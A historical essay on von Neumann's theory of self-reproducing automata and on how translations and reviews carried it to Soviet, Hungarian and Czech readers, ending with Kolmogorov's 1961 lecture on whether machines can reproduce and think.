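# Von Neumann's self-reproducing automata and his singularity remark outside the English-speaking world

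## What von Neumann proposed about machines that reproduce

A self-reproducing automaton is a machine, physical or abstract, that builds a working copy of itself, including the instructions for building further copies. John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Budapest-born mathematician who worked mostly in the United States, developed a logical plan for such a machine between 1948 and 1953. He also argued that a machine could have descendants more complex than itself. Before this work, he had made his name in pure mathematics, worked on the atomic bomb with the Polish-born mathematician Stanisław Ulam and others, and designed the logic of an early electronic computer. In 1958 Ulam reported a conversation in which the two men spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity", a remark that later circulated separately from von Neumann's work on automata.

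Von Neumann's ideas reached readers in the Soviet Union, Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Germany and other countries at different dates, often in fragments. Writers there also imagined self-replicating and runaway machines, some of them much like his. Whether he influenced them depends on exactly what he proposed and when it was published.

### The problem and the parts

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, described two states of mind in which opposite statements seem obvious. Someone thinking about factories sees that a machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it makes. For automaton A to make automaton B, A must contain a complete description of B and also rules for carrying out the work, so A has to be more complicated than B, and each successive machine is simpler than the one that made it.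 Someone thinking about animals and plants sees offspring as complicated as their parents and, over the course of evolution, descendants far more complicated than their ancestors. By "complication" he meant the difficulty and intricacy of what an object can do, and he admitted that the notion was vague. He had evidently heard both reactions often. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, quotes a remark in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958) that von Neumann did not want to be bothered by people who knew that automata can reproduce, or by people who knew that they cannot.

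Von Neumann started from the work of Alan Turing, who in the 1930s had described an idealised computer, a box with a finite number of internal states that reads and writes marks on a paper tape. Turing proved that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any other when given a coded description of it. At the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, von Neumann said in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* that Turing's procedure was too narrow for his purpose in only one respect: a Turing machine's output is more tape, and he wanted a machine that outputs other machines. A universal constructor, the counterpart of Turing's universal machine, can build any machine within a given class from that machine's description.

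To make this precise, von Neumann needed a list of parts. He warned that parts large enough to behave like whole organisms would already do what the theory should explain. If the parts were as small as atoms, the theorist would get stuck on the details of chemistry. He thought that about a dozen kinds of parts would be enough.

Von Neumann's first model of self-reproduction, which his editor Arthur Burks named the kinematic model, describes a machine that assembles parts floating around it. Von Neumann described the parts most fully to a small group of friends in Princeton in June 1948, and Burks reconstructed the account from their notes and memories. Four of the eight kinds of part handled signals. The others were a rigid girder, an organ that welds two parts together, an organ that cuts them apart, and a "muscle" that shrinks to zero length when stimulated. The machine waits for a part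 to bump into it, identifies the part by testing it (for example, by checking whether it passes on a pulse, as a signal organ would but a girder would not), and adds it where the plan requires.

The plan is also made of parts. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, draws it as a zigzag chain of girders. A joint with an extra girder sticking out stands for one, and a bare joint stands for zero. This chain, the description tape, can describe any machine that can be specified.

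### The design, step by step

Let X be any automaton and φ(X) the tape that describes it. Von Neumann's design combines three devices. A is a universal constructor that reads φ(X) and builds X from the parts floating around it. B is a copier that makes two copies of φ(X). C is a controller that switches A and B on in the right order, attaches the finished X to a copy of its tape and releases the pair. None of the three devices can reproduce itself, but the combined machine A + B + C can when it is given its own tape, φ(A + B + C).

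| What happens | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| B turns one tape into two | (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| A builds from one tape, using it up | (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| C joins the new machine to the remaining tape and releases it | (A + B + C), and separately (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |

The last line contains a complete copy of what was in the first. The parent ends up without a tape and so cannot reproduce again. Burks notes that this is easy to fix by having B make three copies instead of two, which leaves parent and offspring with one each. The Hixon lecture changes the order of the steps, but not in a way that matters in substance. There, A builds the new machine first, then B copies the tape and C inserts the copy into the new machine.

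The argument looks circular because C helps to build an object that contains C. Von Neumann replied that he had defined A, B and C for any X before he chose a particular X. He wrote the tape describing the finished combination only after that, and adding the tape doesn't change the machine it describes.

A harder problem is infinite regress. If the tape had to describe everything that goes into the offspring, including the tape itself, it would need a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on. Von Neumann quantified the problem in the manuscript he worked on in 1952 and 1953, where machines occupy rectangles on a grid. A machine's description must contain a number for the state of every cell, six more numbers for position and dimensions, and punctuation between them. For a rectangle of α by β cells, this takes at least 2αβ + 12 cells, more than twice the size of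 the machine, so the description cannot fit inside it.

He solved this problem by using the tape twice. A reads it as instructions for building only A + B + C. B copies it without interpreting it, much as an office machine duplicates punched tape regardless of what the holes mean. The offspring therefore gets its tape by duplication, so the tape doesn't have to be described. B has a fixed size but can copy a tape of any length. Von Neumann saw this step as the way around the rule that a maker must be more complex than its product.

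Von Neumann gave several reasons for having a machine build its copy from a description instead of examining its own body and imitating it part by part. In 1949 he granted that a machine shop could in principle copy objects by inspection, including itself, but he thought this clumsy. The shop would have to turn the object into a description and then the description into a new object, so it might as well start with the description. A body whose parts connect in every direction is also harder to check off piece by piece than a description written as a chain, which has a beginning and an end. A few years later he had a better reason. To find out what state a part is in, the copier must stimulate it and watch the response, and a working machine may respond by changing, whereas the tape that holds the description stays the same while it is read. He also suspected that direct copying would lead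 to logical paradoxes of self-reference, though he offered no proof.

These reasons are good ones for bodies made of molecules, but McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp point out in *Who Needs Genomes?* that they have less force elsewhere. In Tierra, a system from the early 1990s in which small programs multiply inside a computer's memory, any program can read any memory location without disturbing it, and programs normally reproduce by copying their own code directly. Self-reproduction can therefore work through a separate description, but in some settings it doesn't need one.

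### Inheritance and the complexity threshold

If the tape describes A + B + C + D, where D is any further device, the machine produces D along with each copy of itself. Random damage to the working parts A, B or C will usually stop reproduction. Damage to the stretch of tape that describes A, B or C gives sterile offspring. But a change in the stretch that describes D gives offspring with a modified device, D′, and a tape that describes D′, so all later generations inherit the change. Von Neumann included inheritable mutation in what he meant by self-reproduction because he wanted to exclude growing crystals, which multiply in a way but which nobody calls self-reproducing in the interesting sense.

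Von Neumann was probably too strict about mutations in the constructor's own description, since such a mutation can survive. McMullin and colleagues built Tierra programs that carried a coded description of themselves, including the table used to decode it, and found descendants with altered tables that still bred true.

Von Neumann himself drew the comparison with biology. In the Hixon lecture he said that the tape does roughly what a gene does and that copying it is the fundamental act of reproduction, though he added that a real gene probably holds general cues rather than a complete plan. Watson and Crick published the double helix five years later. Biologists and engineers have since matched the scheme to parts of the cell. As Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe it in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, ribosomes correspond to A, the enzyme DNA polymerase to B, the molecules that switch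 genes on and off to C, and DNA to the tape. They add that cells contain complications that have no counterpart in the scheme.

He concluded more generally from the design that there is a complexity threshold, below which machines produce only simpler machines and above which they can produce equally or more complex ones. In 1949 he guessed that the critical number of parts was "in the millions", but said he had no good estimate. He thought that above the threshold the process of machines making machines "can become explosive", with each machine building others more capable than itself.

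This was his most suggestive idea on the subject and also the least developed. The design shows that a parent machine can build something more complicated than itself if it has a tape describing that thing. Mutation could produce such a tape, but most mutations do harm, and nothing in the scheme picks out the good ones. A human engineer could also supply the tape, but then the machines would not have improved themselves. Von Neumann knew about this gap. The last of the five questions he set himself in the 1952 manuscript was whether construction can progress from simpler and less efficient automata to more complicated and more efficient ones. He promised only a partial answer, because he lacked a clear meaning for "efficiency".

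The level at which machines stop degenerating could also be far below his figure of millions. That figure comes from a machine that can build anything in its class, and a machine needs much less ability just to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle cite Barry McMullin's judgement that universal construction is absurd overkill for plain self-replication.

### From floating parts to cells

The kinematic model is easy to picture but very hard to make exact, because someone would have to specify how parts drift, how the machine finds the place to weld, and what happens when things collide. Burks judged that the motion was not worth the difficulty it added, because it was too crude to teach anyone about mechanics and had no bearing on logic and control. When von Neumann discussed the model with Ulam, Ulam suggested a framework of cells as a better subject for mathematics.

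A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state in steps, following a fixed rule that depends on neighbouring cells. In von Neumann's version, the grid is an endless sheet of squares, and each square's next state depends on its own state and those of the four squares that share an edge with it. Each cell can be in any of 29 states. One is blank, twenty belong to cells that carry pulses, rather like wires and switches, and eight are temporary states that a blank cell passes through as it becomes a working one. The right sequence of pulses can turn a blank cell into a piece of wire, or a piece of wire back into a blank cell.

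Only patterns move on this grid. The machine is a large patch of non-blank cells, and its tape is a long row of cells in which one state stands for zero and another for one. To reproduce, the machine extends an arm of cells into empty territory and sets the blank cells there, one by one, to the states listed on the tape. It then copies the tape next to the new machine and sends the new machine a pulse to start it. The logic of A, B, C and φ is unchanged.

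Von Neumann never finished the construction. His manuscript breaks off before the tape unit is complete and contains errors, some of which required considerable redesign. Burks completed the design. Von Neumann also planned three other models, one built from neuron-like elements, one based on differential equations and one involving chance, but these remained plans. The cellular machine's size alone made it impossible to run on the computers of the day. In *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) cite a 1955 estimate by the mathematician John Kemeny that one machine with its tape would need about 200,000 cells. Making a single offspring would take at least twice as many. The first computer implementation, somewhat simplified, came in 1995.

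The theory leaves out much of what a physical machine would need. Von Neumann set aside fuel and energy, though he thought he might later add a battery to the list of parts. The machine cannot repair itself, and Taylor and Dorin note that any outside damage would easily disable it. Von Neumann also did not explain how a first machine could arise without a designer. He called the existence of living things "a miracle of the first magnitude", mitigated only by the fact that once there is one, there will soon be many. He acknowledged that by taking the parts as given, he had left out half of the problem, and possibly the more important half.

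### What appeared in print, and when

For readers outside von Neumann's circle, the order of publication matters more than the order of discovery. His 1948 Hixon lecture, published in the symposium volume in 1951, already contained the constructor, the copier, the controller, the instruction tape, the comparison with genes and the minimum level of complexity, but not the cellular model.

Von Neumann lectured at Princeton in March 1953 on machines and organisms. He had promised his manuscript to the University of Illinois Press and did not want to write up the lectures separately, so Kemeny was to do it for him, drawing on the lectures and two chapters of the manuscript. Kemeny (1955) brought von Neumann's cells to the public in *Man Viewed as a Machine*, which appeared in *Scientific American* in April 1955 under a heading that asked whether man is only a machine. Early in the article, he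 answered a common objection by pointing out that if reproduction means making a thing out of nothing, no machine can do it, "but neither can a human being". *Theoretical Background*, a chapter of a NASA study, quotes this remark.

Much of the rest of the Princeton material went into *The Computer and the Brain*, von Neumann's unfinished comparison of computers with the nervous system, which appeared in 1958. The book leaves out self-reproduction, the subject of the fourth lecture, so its readers would not have learned about the tape. Shannon's survey, published the same year in the same memorial issue as Ulam's tribute, gave mathematicians a short account of both models, including the 29 states and the critical size. The 1949 lectures and the manuscript itself did not appear until 1966, in Burks's edition, which was the first published book by von Neumann to give the details of the cellular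 machine.

In *Artificial Living Plants*, the American mathematician Edward Moore (1956) credited von Neumann with solving the main logical problem but complained that his machine would have no use, since it used finished parts from a stock room. Moore proposed a machine that would use raw materials instead. It would sit on a seashore, take magnesium and other elements from the water, silicon from the sand and energy from sunlight, make wires, gears and relays, and assemble them into a copy of itself. People would harvest these artificial plants for their metal, as they harvest cotton. Moore expected chemistry to be the hardest part, and he thought the plants should be small or very thin, because the energy they need grows with mass while the sunlight they receive grows only with area.

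The attraction of the plants was exponential growth. If their number doubled every year, one plant would become more than a billion after thirty years. Moore warned that they "would soon fill up the oceans and the continents" if nobody limited them, and he called for international controls. He also preferred that, at least at first, they copy themselves exactly, in case they took on undesirable characteristics. His article, which appeared in a popular magazine and named von Neumann, thus described the problem of the runaway replicator, a self-reproducing machine whose numbers or evolution escape its makers' control. Von Neumann's published scheme of 1951 includes mutation but no warning of this kind.

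### How to tell descent from resemblance

An idea descends from von Neumann if its author took it from him, directly or through someone else. The clearest evidence is that the author names him, though a writer may attach a famous name to an idea they had already reached another way.

Dates and access provide a different kind of evidence. They rule out descent from von Neumann if the author could not have read him, or a report of him, in time; otherwise they show only that descent was possible. For an author who read no English, the relevant date is that of a translation or a review.

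It also counts if the work has a feature specific to von Neumann. The best candidate is the description tape, which the machine both follows as instructions and copies, since a writer who only wants machines that multiply has no need to think of it. This clue gets weaker with time. Once biologists had shown that cells both copy their DNA and read it as instructions, anyone could find the same arrangement in a genetics textbook. A tape of this kind would be strong evidence in a story from 1952 but much weaker evidence in one from 1975.

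Resemblance without any of this proves little, because the general idea is old and easy to reach. Anyone who has seen living things reproduce can imagine a machine doing the same, without any mathematics. Samuel Butler was writing about machines that reproduce and evolve by 1872, when his novel *Erewhon* appeared (Taylor, 2024). Two later writers could arrive at similar machines without having heard of each other, either because both knew Butler or Darwin or because each thought of the idea independently. The alarming numbers are no better as evidence, since any author who starts with one machine and doubles the total every year will reach Moore's billion in about thirty years.

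## Which texts could be read abroad, and when

Foreign readers could learn about von Neumann's automata from three main texts. The Hixon lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, includes the description tape, *The Computer and the Brain* omits it, and *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* describes the cellular machine in full. Someone in Moscow or Budapest could know one of these for years without having seen the other two, so there is no single date when von Neumann's work on automata became known in a country.

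The texts could be read abroad no earlier than their English editions of 1951, 1958 and 1966. Pergamon Press also reprinted the Hixon lecture in the fifth volume of von Neumann's *Collected Works*, which is dated 1963 in *John von Neumann books*, a list on MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics website. MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures* records that *The Computer and the Brain* came out in May 1958 with a preface by von Neumann's widow Klara. A 2012 edition has a foreword by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which belongs to the later history of the singularity remark. MacTutor lists 24 volumes under von Neumann's name, counting later editions separately, and only six came out while he was alive.

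The table gives the translations that a bibliography, a surviving copy or a later edition dates securely. It is not a complete list.

| Text | Language and year | Publisher or series | People and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* | English, 1951 | Wiley, New York | Lloyd Jeffress edited the symposium volume |
| | Russian, 1960 | Fizmatgiz, Moscow | With Turing's essay on thinking machines; preface by Sofya Yanovskaya |
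| | Hungarian, 2003, perhaps already 1965 | Typotex, Budapest (2003) | László Ropolyi edited the 2003 selection |
| *The Computer and the Brain* | English, 1958 | Yale University Press | Preface by Klara von Neumann |
| | Russian, 1960 | *Kiberneticheskii sbornik*, no. 1, Foreign Literature Publishing House, Moscow | In a collection with other work on machines and brains |
| | Hungarian, 1964 | Publisher not established | Typotex published the text again in 2003 and 2023 |
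| *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* | English, 1966 | University of Illinois Press, Urbana and London | Arthur Burks edited and completed it |

### Moscow, 1956 to 1965

A Soviet publisher would have had trouble defending the Hixon lecture in the early 1950s. Pospelov and Fet (1998), in *Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia*, describe how comparable books were received. Soviet libraries put Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), the founding work of a general science of control and communication in animals and machines, in their restricted stacks. Wiener thought that the same models could describe machines, organisms and societies, whereas official Marxist philosophy held that higher forms of matter cannot be reduced to lower ones. In March 1950 the journal *Voprosy filosofii* ("Problems of Philosophy") attacked parts of mathematical logic in response to Russian translations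 of two foreign textbooks. The logician Sofya Yanovskaya had edited one of them and written its preface.

Six years later, in 1956, the climate had changed enough for the Foreign Literature Publishing House to issue *Avtomaty*, the Russian version of *Automata Studies*, in the same year as the American original. The collection, edited by Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy, included von Neumann's paper on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The Russian volume also included a translation of McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, which treats nerve cells as logical switches. A Soviet mathematician could therefore know von Neumann as a theorist of automata by 1956, although his paper in the volume is not about self-reproduction.

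Both texts that then existed in English came out in Russian in 1960. Fizmatgiz, the state publisher for physics and mathematics, published the Hixon lecture in one book with Turing's 1950 essay, whose Russian title, "Can a Machine Think?", became the title of the book. Yanovskaya, whose earlier logic translation had helped to provoke the 1950 attack, wrote the preface. Jiří Kopřiva (1962), in *Automaty a mozek* ("Automata and the Brain"), a Czech survey, cites her preface for the view that a machine's ability to imitate some mental work by following algorithms does not prove that thought itself is algorithmic. Soviet readers thus encountered the description tape in a book about whether machines can think, in which Yanovskaya cautioned against concluding too quickly that they can.

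The 1960 book contains both essays, but libraries and authors often list it under Turing. A Soviet reference to "Turing, 1960" may therefore be to von Neumann's lecture, which can mislead anyone tracing influence through footnotes. Kopřiva gave the two essays a single reference number, which he used on one page for Turing's question about thinking and on another for von Neumann's argument about networks of nerve cells.

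*The Computer and the Brain* appeared in the first issue of *Kiberneticheskii sbornik* ("Cybernetics Collection"), from the same publisher as *Avtomaty*, along with a symposium on designing machines that imitate the behaviour of the human brain. The book had taken two years to appear in Russian, and the Hixon lecture had taken nine. Soviet readers without English therefore encountered both works in the same year, although the ideas about self-reproduction were ten years older than the book.

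Burks notes at the head of his 1969 report that his paper "Cellular Automata" had appeared in Russian in 1965, in *Theory of Finite and Probabilistic Automata*, a volume M. A. Gavrilov edited for the Moscow publisher Nauka. Soviet specialists could therefore read an account of cellular automata by Burks, who was then editing von Neumann's manuscript, a year before the English book existed. The paper was only twelve pages long, while the design takes up about 290 pages of the book, so it cannot have contained the whole construction. But Burks reused some of its figures in 1969 to explain von Neumann's machine, which suggests that the Russian text went beyond a general description of cells.

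### Budapest, 1964 and after

Von Neumann wrote all three texts in English, so readers in his native Budapest needed translations as much as readers in Moscow did. *Az IAS (vagy Neumann-) számítógép*, a panel from a Hungarian exhibition about his life, shows a 1964 Hungarian edition of *The Computer and the Brain* beside an English edition from 2000. The Hungarian edition came out six years after the original and four years after the Russian translation.

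In 1965 the Economics and Law Publishing House in Budapest published a selection of von Neumann's lectures and essays. Lukács Ernőné (Mrs Ernő Lukács) edited it, and Mária Augusztinovics and András Bródy worked on the selection and the translations. It included late scientific essays, early papers on game theory, and von Neumann's 1946 statement to a United States Senate committee on atomic energy. Ropolyi describes the volume in his preface to another Hungarian selection, *Neumann János válogatott írásai* (2023).

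The Hixon lecture may well have been among those late essays. Ropolyi writes that he took several important essays from the 1965 volume for his own 2003 selection, which includes the lecture, but he does not say which ones. Anyone claiming that a particular Hungarian author learned of the description tape from a Hungarian book in the 1960s would have to check the contents page of the 1965 volume.

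The book on the brain appeared in Ropolyi's first selection as *A számológép és az agy*, which uses an older word for a calculating machine. In 2023, after reviewing the volume's terminology, he changed *számológép* to *számítógép*, the modern word for a computer. A catalogue search for the modern title alone can miss the earlier edition.

Hungary also had a source that needed no translation, von Neumann's correspondence with the physicist Rudolf Ortvay. The Hungarian physics journal *Fizikai Szemle* published letters by both men in 1973, 1975 and 1979. Historians can use these letters to follow von Neumann's thinking, but a Hungarian novelist or engineer of the 1950s could have known their contents only through personal contact.

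### Prague by way of Moscow

A Russian edition could serve readers outside the Soviet Union. The bibliography of Kopřiva's survey lists twelve works, six in Russian and six in Czech. Both of von Neumann's texts are listed in Russian translation. Kopřiva used Czech translations where he had them, such as those of a Soviet textbook on computers and W. Ross Ashby's introduction to cybernetics, which a Prague publisher had issued in 1961. He therefore probably knew of no Czech version of von Neumann.

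His survey appeared in *Pokroky matematiky, fyziky a astronomie*, a journal that had published Czech translations of Soviet writing on cybernetics since its first volume. In 1956 it printed Sobolev, Kitov and Ljapunov's *Základní rysy kybernetiky* ("Basic Features of Cybernetics") and then Kolman's *Co je to kybernetika* ("What Is Cybernetics"), which had appeared in *Voprosy filosofii* the year before. Mathematical logic had been attacked in *Voprosy filosofii* in 1950, but by 1956 Czech editors were taking an introduction to cybernetics from it.

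By 1962, someone who read only Czech could learn a good part of von Neumann's scheme from Kopřiva's survey. Kopřiva discussed whether automata could reproduce, used this as an example of why coded instructions must be exact and complete, and referred to genes' ability to store and transmit information. He also compared the computer with the nervous system in detail. Readers who relied on the survey also got its mistakes, such as its dating of Turing's proof about the universal machine to 1927, when Turing was still at school.

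The idea of the tape therefore reached readers who knew only Czech through a 1962 Czech article, which drew on a 1960 Russian book, which in turn drew on an English volume of 1951. The Czech account still derives from von Neumann, but it could have been written and read without consulting his English text. Russian was a compulsory school subject in Czechoslovakia and Hungary, so many educated people there could read the Moscow editions. Establishing whether Hungarians used these editions as Kopřiva did would require checking the footnotes in their own work.

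### Originals, popular accounts and duplicated notes

Some readers abroad did not need a translation. Zdeněk Wünsch (1968), a Prague medical researcher who worked on cybernetics, reviewed Burks's edition in the Czech journal *Kybernetika*. He treated the Hixon lecture as already known to his readers, gave its title in English, and remarked that the 1949 lectures contained earlier versions of its main formulations. Six years earlier, Kopřiva had cited the same lecture only in Russian. Both men wrote in Czech for technical readers, so a country's translations cannot establish which edition a given author had read.

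Wünsch also wrote that before 1966 von Neumann's unfinished work had circulated "in the hands of a few" as stencilled fragments and lecture notes. These papers became the starting point for a series of studies of construction and self-reproduction, and authors often cited them although most people could not obtain them.

By Wünsch's account, a few specialists could have read parts of the 1949 lectures or of the cellular design ten years or more before the book appeared. He does not say where the copies went, however, and they may have stayed largely among American researchers. He also gives a reason to distrust citations, because if authors regularly cited papers that were hard to get, some of them probably took the reference from somebody else's bibliography. A footnote to an unpublished von Neumann manuscript therefore shows that an author had heard of it, but only a detail unavailable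 elsewhere would show that the author had read it.

Readers could also learn about a book from reviews. Anyone with access to the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* could read Shannon's 1958 survey eight years before Burks's edition appeared. Wünsch summarized the five lectures and then the five chapters of the manuscript in Czech, from the opening questions and the 29 states to the tape and the finished constructor. He judged that the design now had mainly historical value, because later authors had produced neater ones. He was still interested in the aims and reasons behind it, and observed that many of the tasks von Neumann had set himself remained unsolved.

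Kemeny's 1955 article and Moore's 1956 article in *Scientific American* were easier to read and required no mathematical training, which makes them a more plausible source for a fiction writer than the Hixon volume. An engineer in Warsaw or Leningrad who read English and could get the magazine had a clear account of self-reproducing machines before the first Russian translation appeared.

By the late 1960s, popular Soviet books had made von Neumann's name familiar to a much larger public. *Kybernetika* reviewed one of these books, A. Lerner's *Foundations of Cybernetics* (Moscow, 1967), in the same pages as Wünsch's review. Lerner wrote for teachers, engineers, doctors and able secondary-school pupils, and he included short biographies and portraits of major figures, including von Neumann. The publisher printed 40,000 copies. A bound copy cost 78 kopecks, while Burks's edition cost ten dollars.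 The review of Lerner's book does not, however, mention self-reproducing machines among its topics.

### What a date can rule out

Since readers crossed borders by way of languages, it is more useful to sort the dates by the language a person needed than by country. These are the earliest secure dates for the main ideas:

| Idea | English | Russian | Czech | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description tape and its comparison with genes | 1951 | 1960 | 1962, in Kopřiva's survey | 2003, perhaps 1965 |
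| Detailed comparison of computer and brain | 1951 in part, 1958 as a book | 1960 | 1962, in Kopřiva's survey | 1964 |
| Cellular machine | 1955 in outline, 1966 in full | 1965, in Burks's paper | 1968, in Wünsch's review | No secure date |
| The 1949 remarks on "explosive" construction and millions of parts | 1966 | Not before 1966 | Not before 1966 | Not before 1966 |

Before 1958, people in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia or Hungary needed English, or an acquaintance who could explain it, to learn about the tape. The Russian volume of 1956 dealt with unreliable parts, and *The Computer and the Brain* did not yet exist in any language. By 1961, a reader of Russian in any of the three countries could read about both the tape and the comparison with the brain, and could learn of the complexity threshold from the Hixon lecture.

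The last row is the most useful for detecting influence. The Hixon lecture describes the minimum level in general terms, but the remark that construction above it can become explosive comes from the 1949 lectures. If a Soviet author wrote in 1961 about machines whose descendants improve at an explosive rate, that author could not have taken the wording from any text by von Neumann then published. The author must have seen duplicated notes, spoken to someone who had, or got the idea elsewhere. Few people had the notes, so the idea is much more likely to have come from elsewhere unless there is evidence of a contact.

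A late translation is much weaker evidence of ignorance. Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out in Russian only in 1958, but Kolman had explained cybernetics to Soviet readers in 1955, and the article by Sobolev and colleagues was available even in Czech by 1956. Soviet specialists knew about the subject before the public could buy the book. According to Pospelov and Fet, this was because the founders of Soviet cybernetics mostly worked in closed institutes and enterprises, many of them in the military. News of foreign computers had reached the country fairly quickly, and work on Soviet machines began mainly to meet military needs. The first Soviet monograph on computers and programming was classified, and readers had to show a security clearance to see it.

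Access therefore depended heavily on a person's job. In 1953 an engineer in a defence institute might have had foreign work that a schoolteacher could not order from any library. No surviving library record shows that this work included the Hixon volume, so it is only possible that it did. Because of that possibility, 1960 cannot serve as the starting date for all Soviet knowledge of the description tape, though it is a fair starting date for the general reading public.

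Once the Russian translation existed, any Soviet author could in principle have read it, but most probably did not. Print runs and later citations would help show how widely the 1960 book circulated, but even a large printing would not show that a particular novelist had read it. For a late-1950s story about multiplying machines, the author's profession, languages and friends are better evidence than the publication date of a translation.

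## Can machines reproduce and improve themselves? The Soviet debate after 1961

On 6 April 1961, soon after von Neumann's Hixon lecture had come out in Russian, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov lectured at Moscow State University on "Automata and Life". Kolmogorov (1903–1987) had laid the foundations of modern probability theory. He had prepared the lecture for a seminar of staff and postgraduates in the mathematics and mechanics faculty, but it became a public event for anyone who wanted to hear a famous scientist, according to the commentary on his letter to Aksel Berg. Berg, an admiral and radio engineer, headed the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics.

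Kolmogorov opened with three questions. The first was whether machines can reproduce their kind, and whether "progressive evolution" along the way can lead to machines better than the originals. The second was whether machines can have emotions, and the third was whether they can have desires and set themselves problems that their builders never gave them. The wording varies between versions. Taylor and Dorin report, from Kolmogorov's assistant, that the second question in Kolmogorov's own abstract was whether machines can think as well as feel.

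Von Neumann had asked almost the same thing as Kolmogorov's first question in his still unpublished 1952 manuscript, and his complexity threshold was a partial answer, backed by a design. Kolmogorov offered no design, neither a list of parts nor a description tape. He wanted to show that nobody had a good reason to answer no.

Kolmogorov also dealt with different doubts from von Neumann, and did not mention von Neumann's initial worry that machines must degenerate from one generation to the next. One objection he answered was that a machine is by definition something a human being makes each time, so a machine made by another machine doesn't count and the question disappears. Kolmogorov thought it hardly sensible to avoid an interesting question by defining "machine" so narrowly.

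The other objection came from mathematical logic. Any sufficiently rich formal system contains questions that seem to have a definite answer but that the system cannot settle. Some people concluded that machines can work inside a system, while only people can think up the answers from outside it. Kolmogorov replied that by this argument people cannot think either, since it credits them with correct answers to every question and unlimited powers of calculation. He joked that to carry out calculations of unlimited length, humanity would have to settle the stars and hand the work down by inheritance.

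### The argument and its weak points

Kolmogorov condensed his position into five theses. The first three, together with his remarks elsewhere in the lecture, make up this argument:

1. Whether something is alive, or thinks, depends on what it does and not on what it is made of.
2. Living and thinking beings are material systems of finite complexity, and nothing besides matter is needed to explain them.
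3. A system with a very large number of elements, each of which works in a purely "arithmetical" way, can have qualitatively new properties.
4. It is therefore possible in principle to make living and thinking beings artificially.

Kolmogorov's first premise conflicted with the view of Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who had defined life as the form of existence of protein bodies. Kolmogorov called this definition progressive and correct for as long as people knew only the life that had developed on Earth. In the age of space travel, they might meet beings built quite differently, and in his view a highly organised creature could look like a thin film of mould spread over rocks. He suggested testing for thought by conversation, counting a material system as thinking if one can sensibly discuss problems of modern science or literature with it. He argued that people must accept the conclusion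 if they define life and thought by function, but he did not prove that they have to define them this way.

He defended the second premise mostly by appealing to materialism, which his audience officially shared. According to Taylor and Dorin's summary, he argued in a 1964 paper, which grew out of this lecture and two others, that a materialist has no fundamental argument against answering yes to his questions. If organisms can do these things and are made of matter, then machines should in principle be able to do them too.

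The third premise needed the most defense, because critics pointed out that much human skill seems continuous. In the lecture as reprinted in *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kolman and Pekelis, 1968), Kolmogorov considered a skier on a slalom course, whose path is a smooth curve and not a series of separate steps. He thought it most likely that the brain's intuition of a smooth line comes from a mechanism with separate states, and he saw no justified argument that such mechanisms can do less than continuous ones.

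Size was another difficulty. Kolmogorov asked how much information is needed before something like life or consciousness appears, and he sorted numbers by what one can do with them in practice. A number is small if one can go through every possible circuit with that many elements. It is medium if one can go through the elements but not all the circuits, and large if one cannot go through the elements but can devise a system of names for them. He gave rough limits of 3, 1,000 and 10<sup>100</sup> for a human being, and 10, 10<sup>10</sup> and 10<sup>10<sup>10</sup></sup> for a machine. The human limit for small numbers is so low because the number of circuits grows quickly. Three switches have eight settings, and if each setting can turn a lamp on or off, there are 256 ways of wiring three switches and 4,294,967,296 ways of wiring five.

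This is the closest Kolmogorov came to von Neumann's complexity threshold, but the resemblance is slight. Von Neumann's guess of "millions" referred to the parts a machine needs if its descendants are not to degenerate, whereas Kolmogorov was describing how soon a system built from simple elements has more possible arrangements than anyone could list. He concluded that problems that can only be solved by searching through a large number of cases will stay out of reach of any machine, however far technology advances. But he doubted that thinking works by such searches. He estimated that the slalom skier takes in and processes far more information in ten seconds than passes through a mathematician's head in forty seconds of intense work, so a model of conscious thought might need far fewer elements than a model of the whole brain.

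The third premise, that large systems can have new properties, does not by itself show that life is one of them. Life is one because living bodies exist and, by the second premise, are themselves large material systems. The argument therefore establishes a possibility, but not how to realise it or how long that would take.

It also barely covers improvement, which was half of the opening question. Kolmogorov discussed that separately, in a passage about purpose. He found the common definition of cybernetics, as the study of control systems with goals fixed in advance, too narrow, because cybernetics should also explain how ordinary cause and effect produces systems that can be regarded as acting purposefully. A crystal seed grows in a suitable medium, though it has no distinguishable organs, so he placed crystals somewhere in between. He asked who sets a living species' goal of developing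 further, if not the system itself, as it weeds out unfit specimens and multiplies the better ones. He added that the goals themselves change during evolution, and that anyone imitating life with automata must take this into account.

Kolmogorov included selection, which von Neumann's scheme lacked, but did not explain how inheritance works. He said that he was leaving out physical construction, energy and chemistry, and was interested only in how the ability to preserve and accumulate information arises.

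### What he thought cybernetics had not done

Kolmogorov counted himself among the "extremely reckless" cyberneticists, who see no limits in principle to the cybernetic approach to life. But he argued in his fourth thesis that real progress was considerably more modest than popular books and articles suggested, and that writers who described machines as learning or composing often had a very crude idea of how people do these things.

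Kolmogorov's main example was a method of machine composition. The machine stores about seventy songs. It takes the first four notes of one, finds every place in the stored songs where this sequence occurs, chooses one of the places at random and copies the next note. Then it repeats the procedure with the latest four notes. If the machine matched seven notes instead of four, it would almost always reproduce a stored song to the end, because two songs rarely share seven notes in a row. To build a machine that composes well, he thought, a designer would have to understand how beings that need music differ from beings that do not, since otherwise the machine would model only the outward features of composing.

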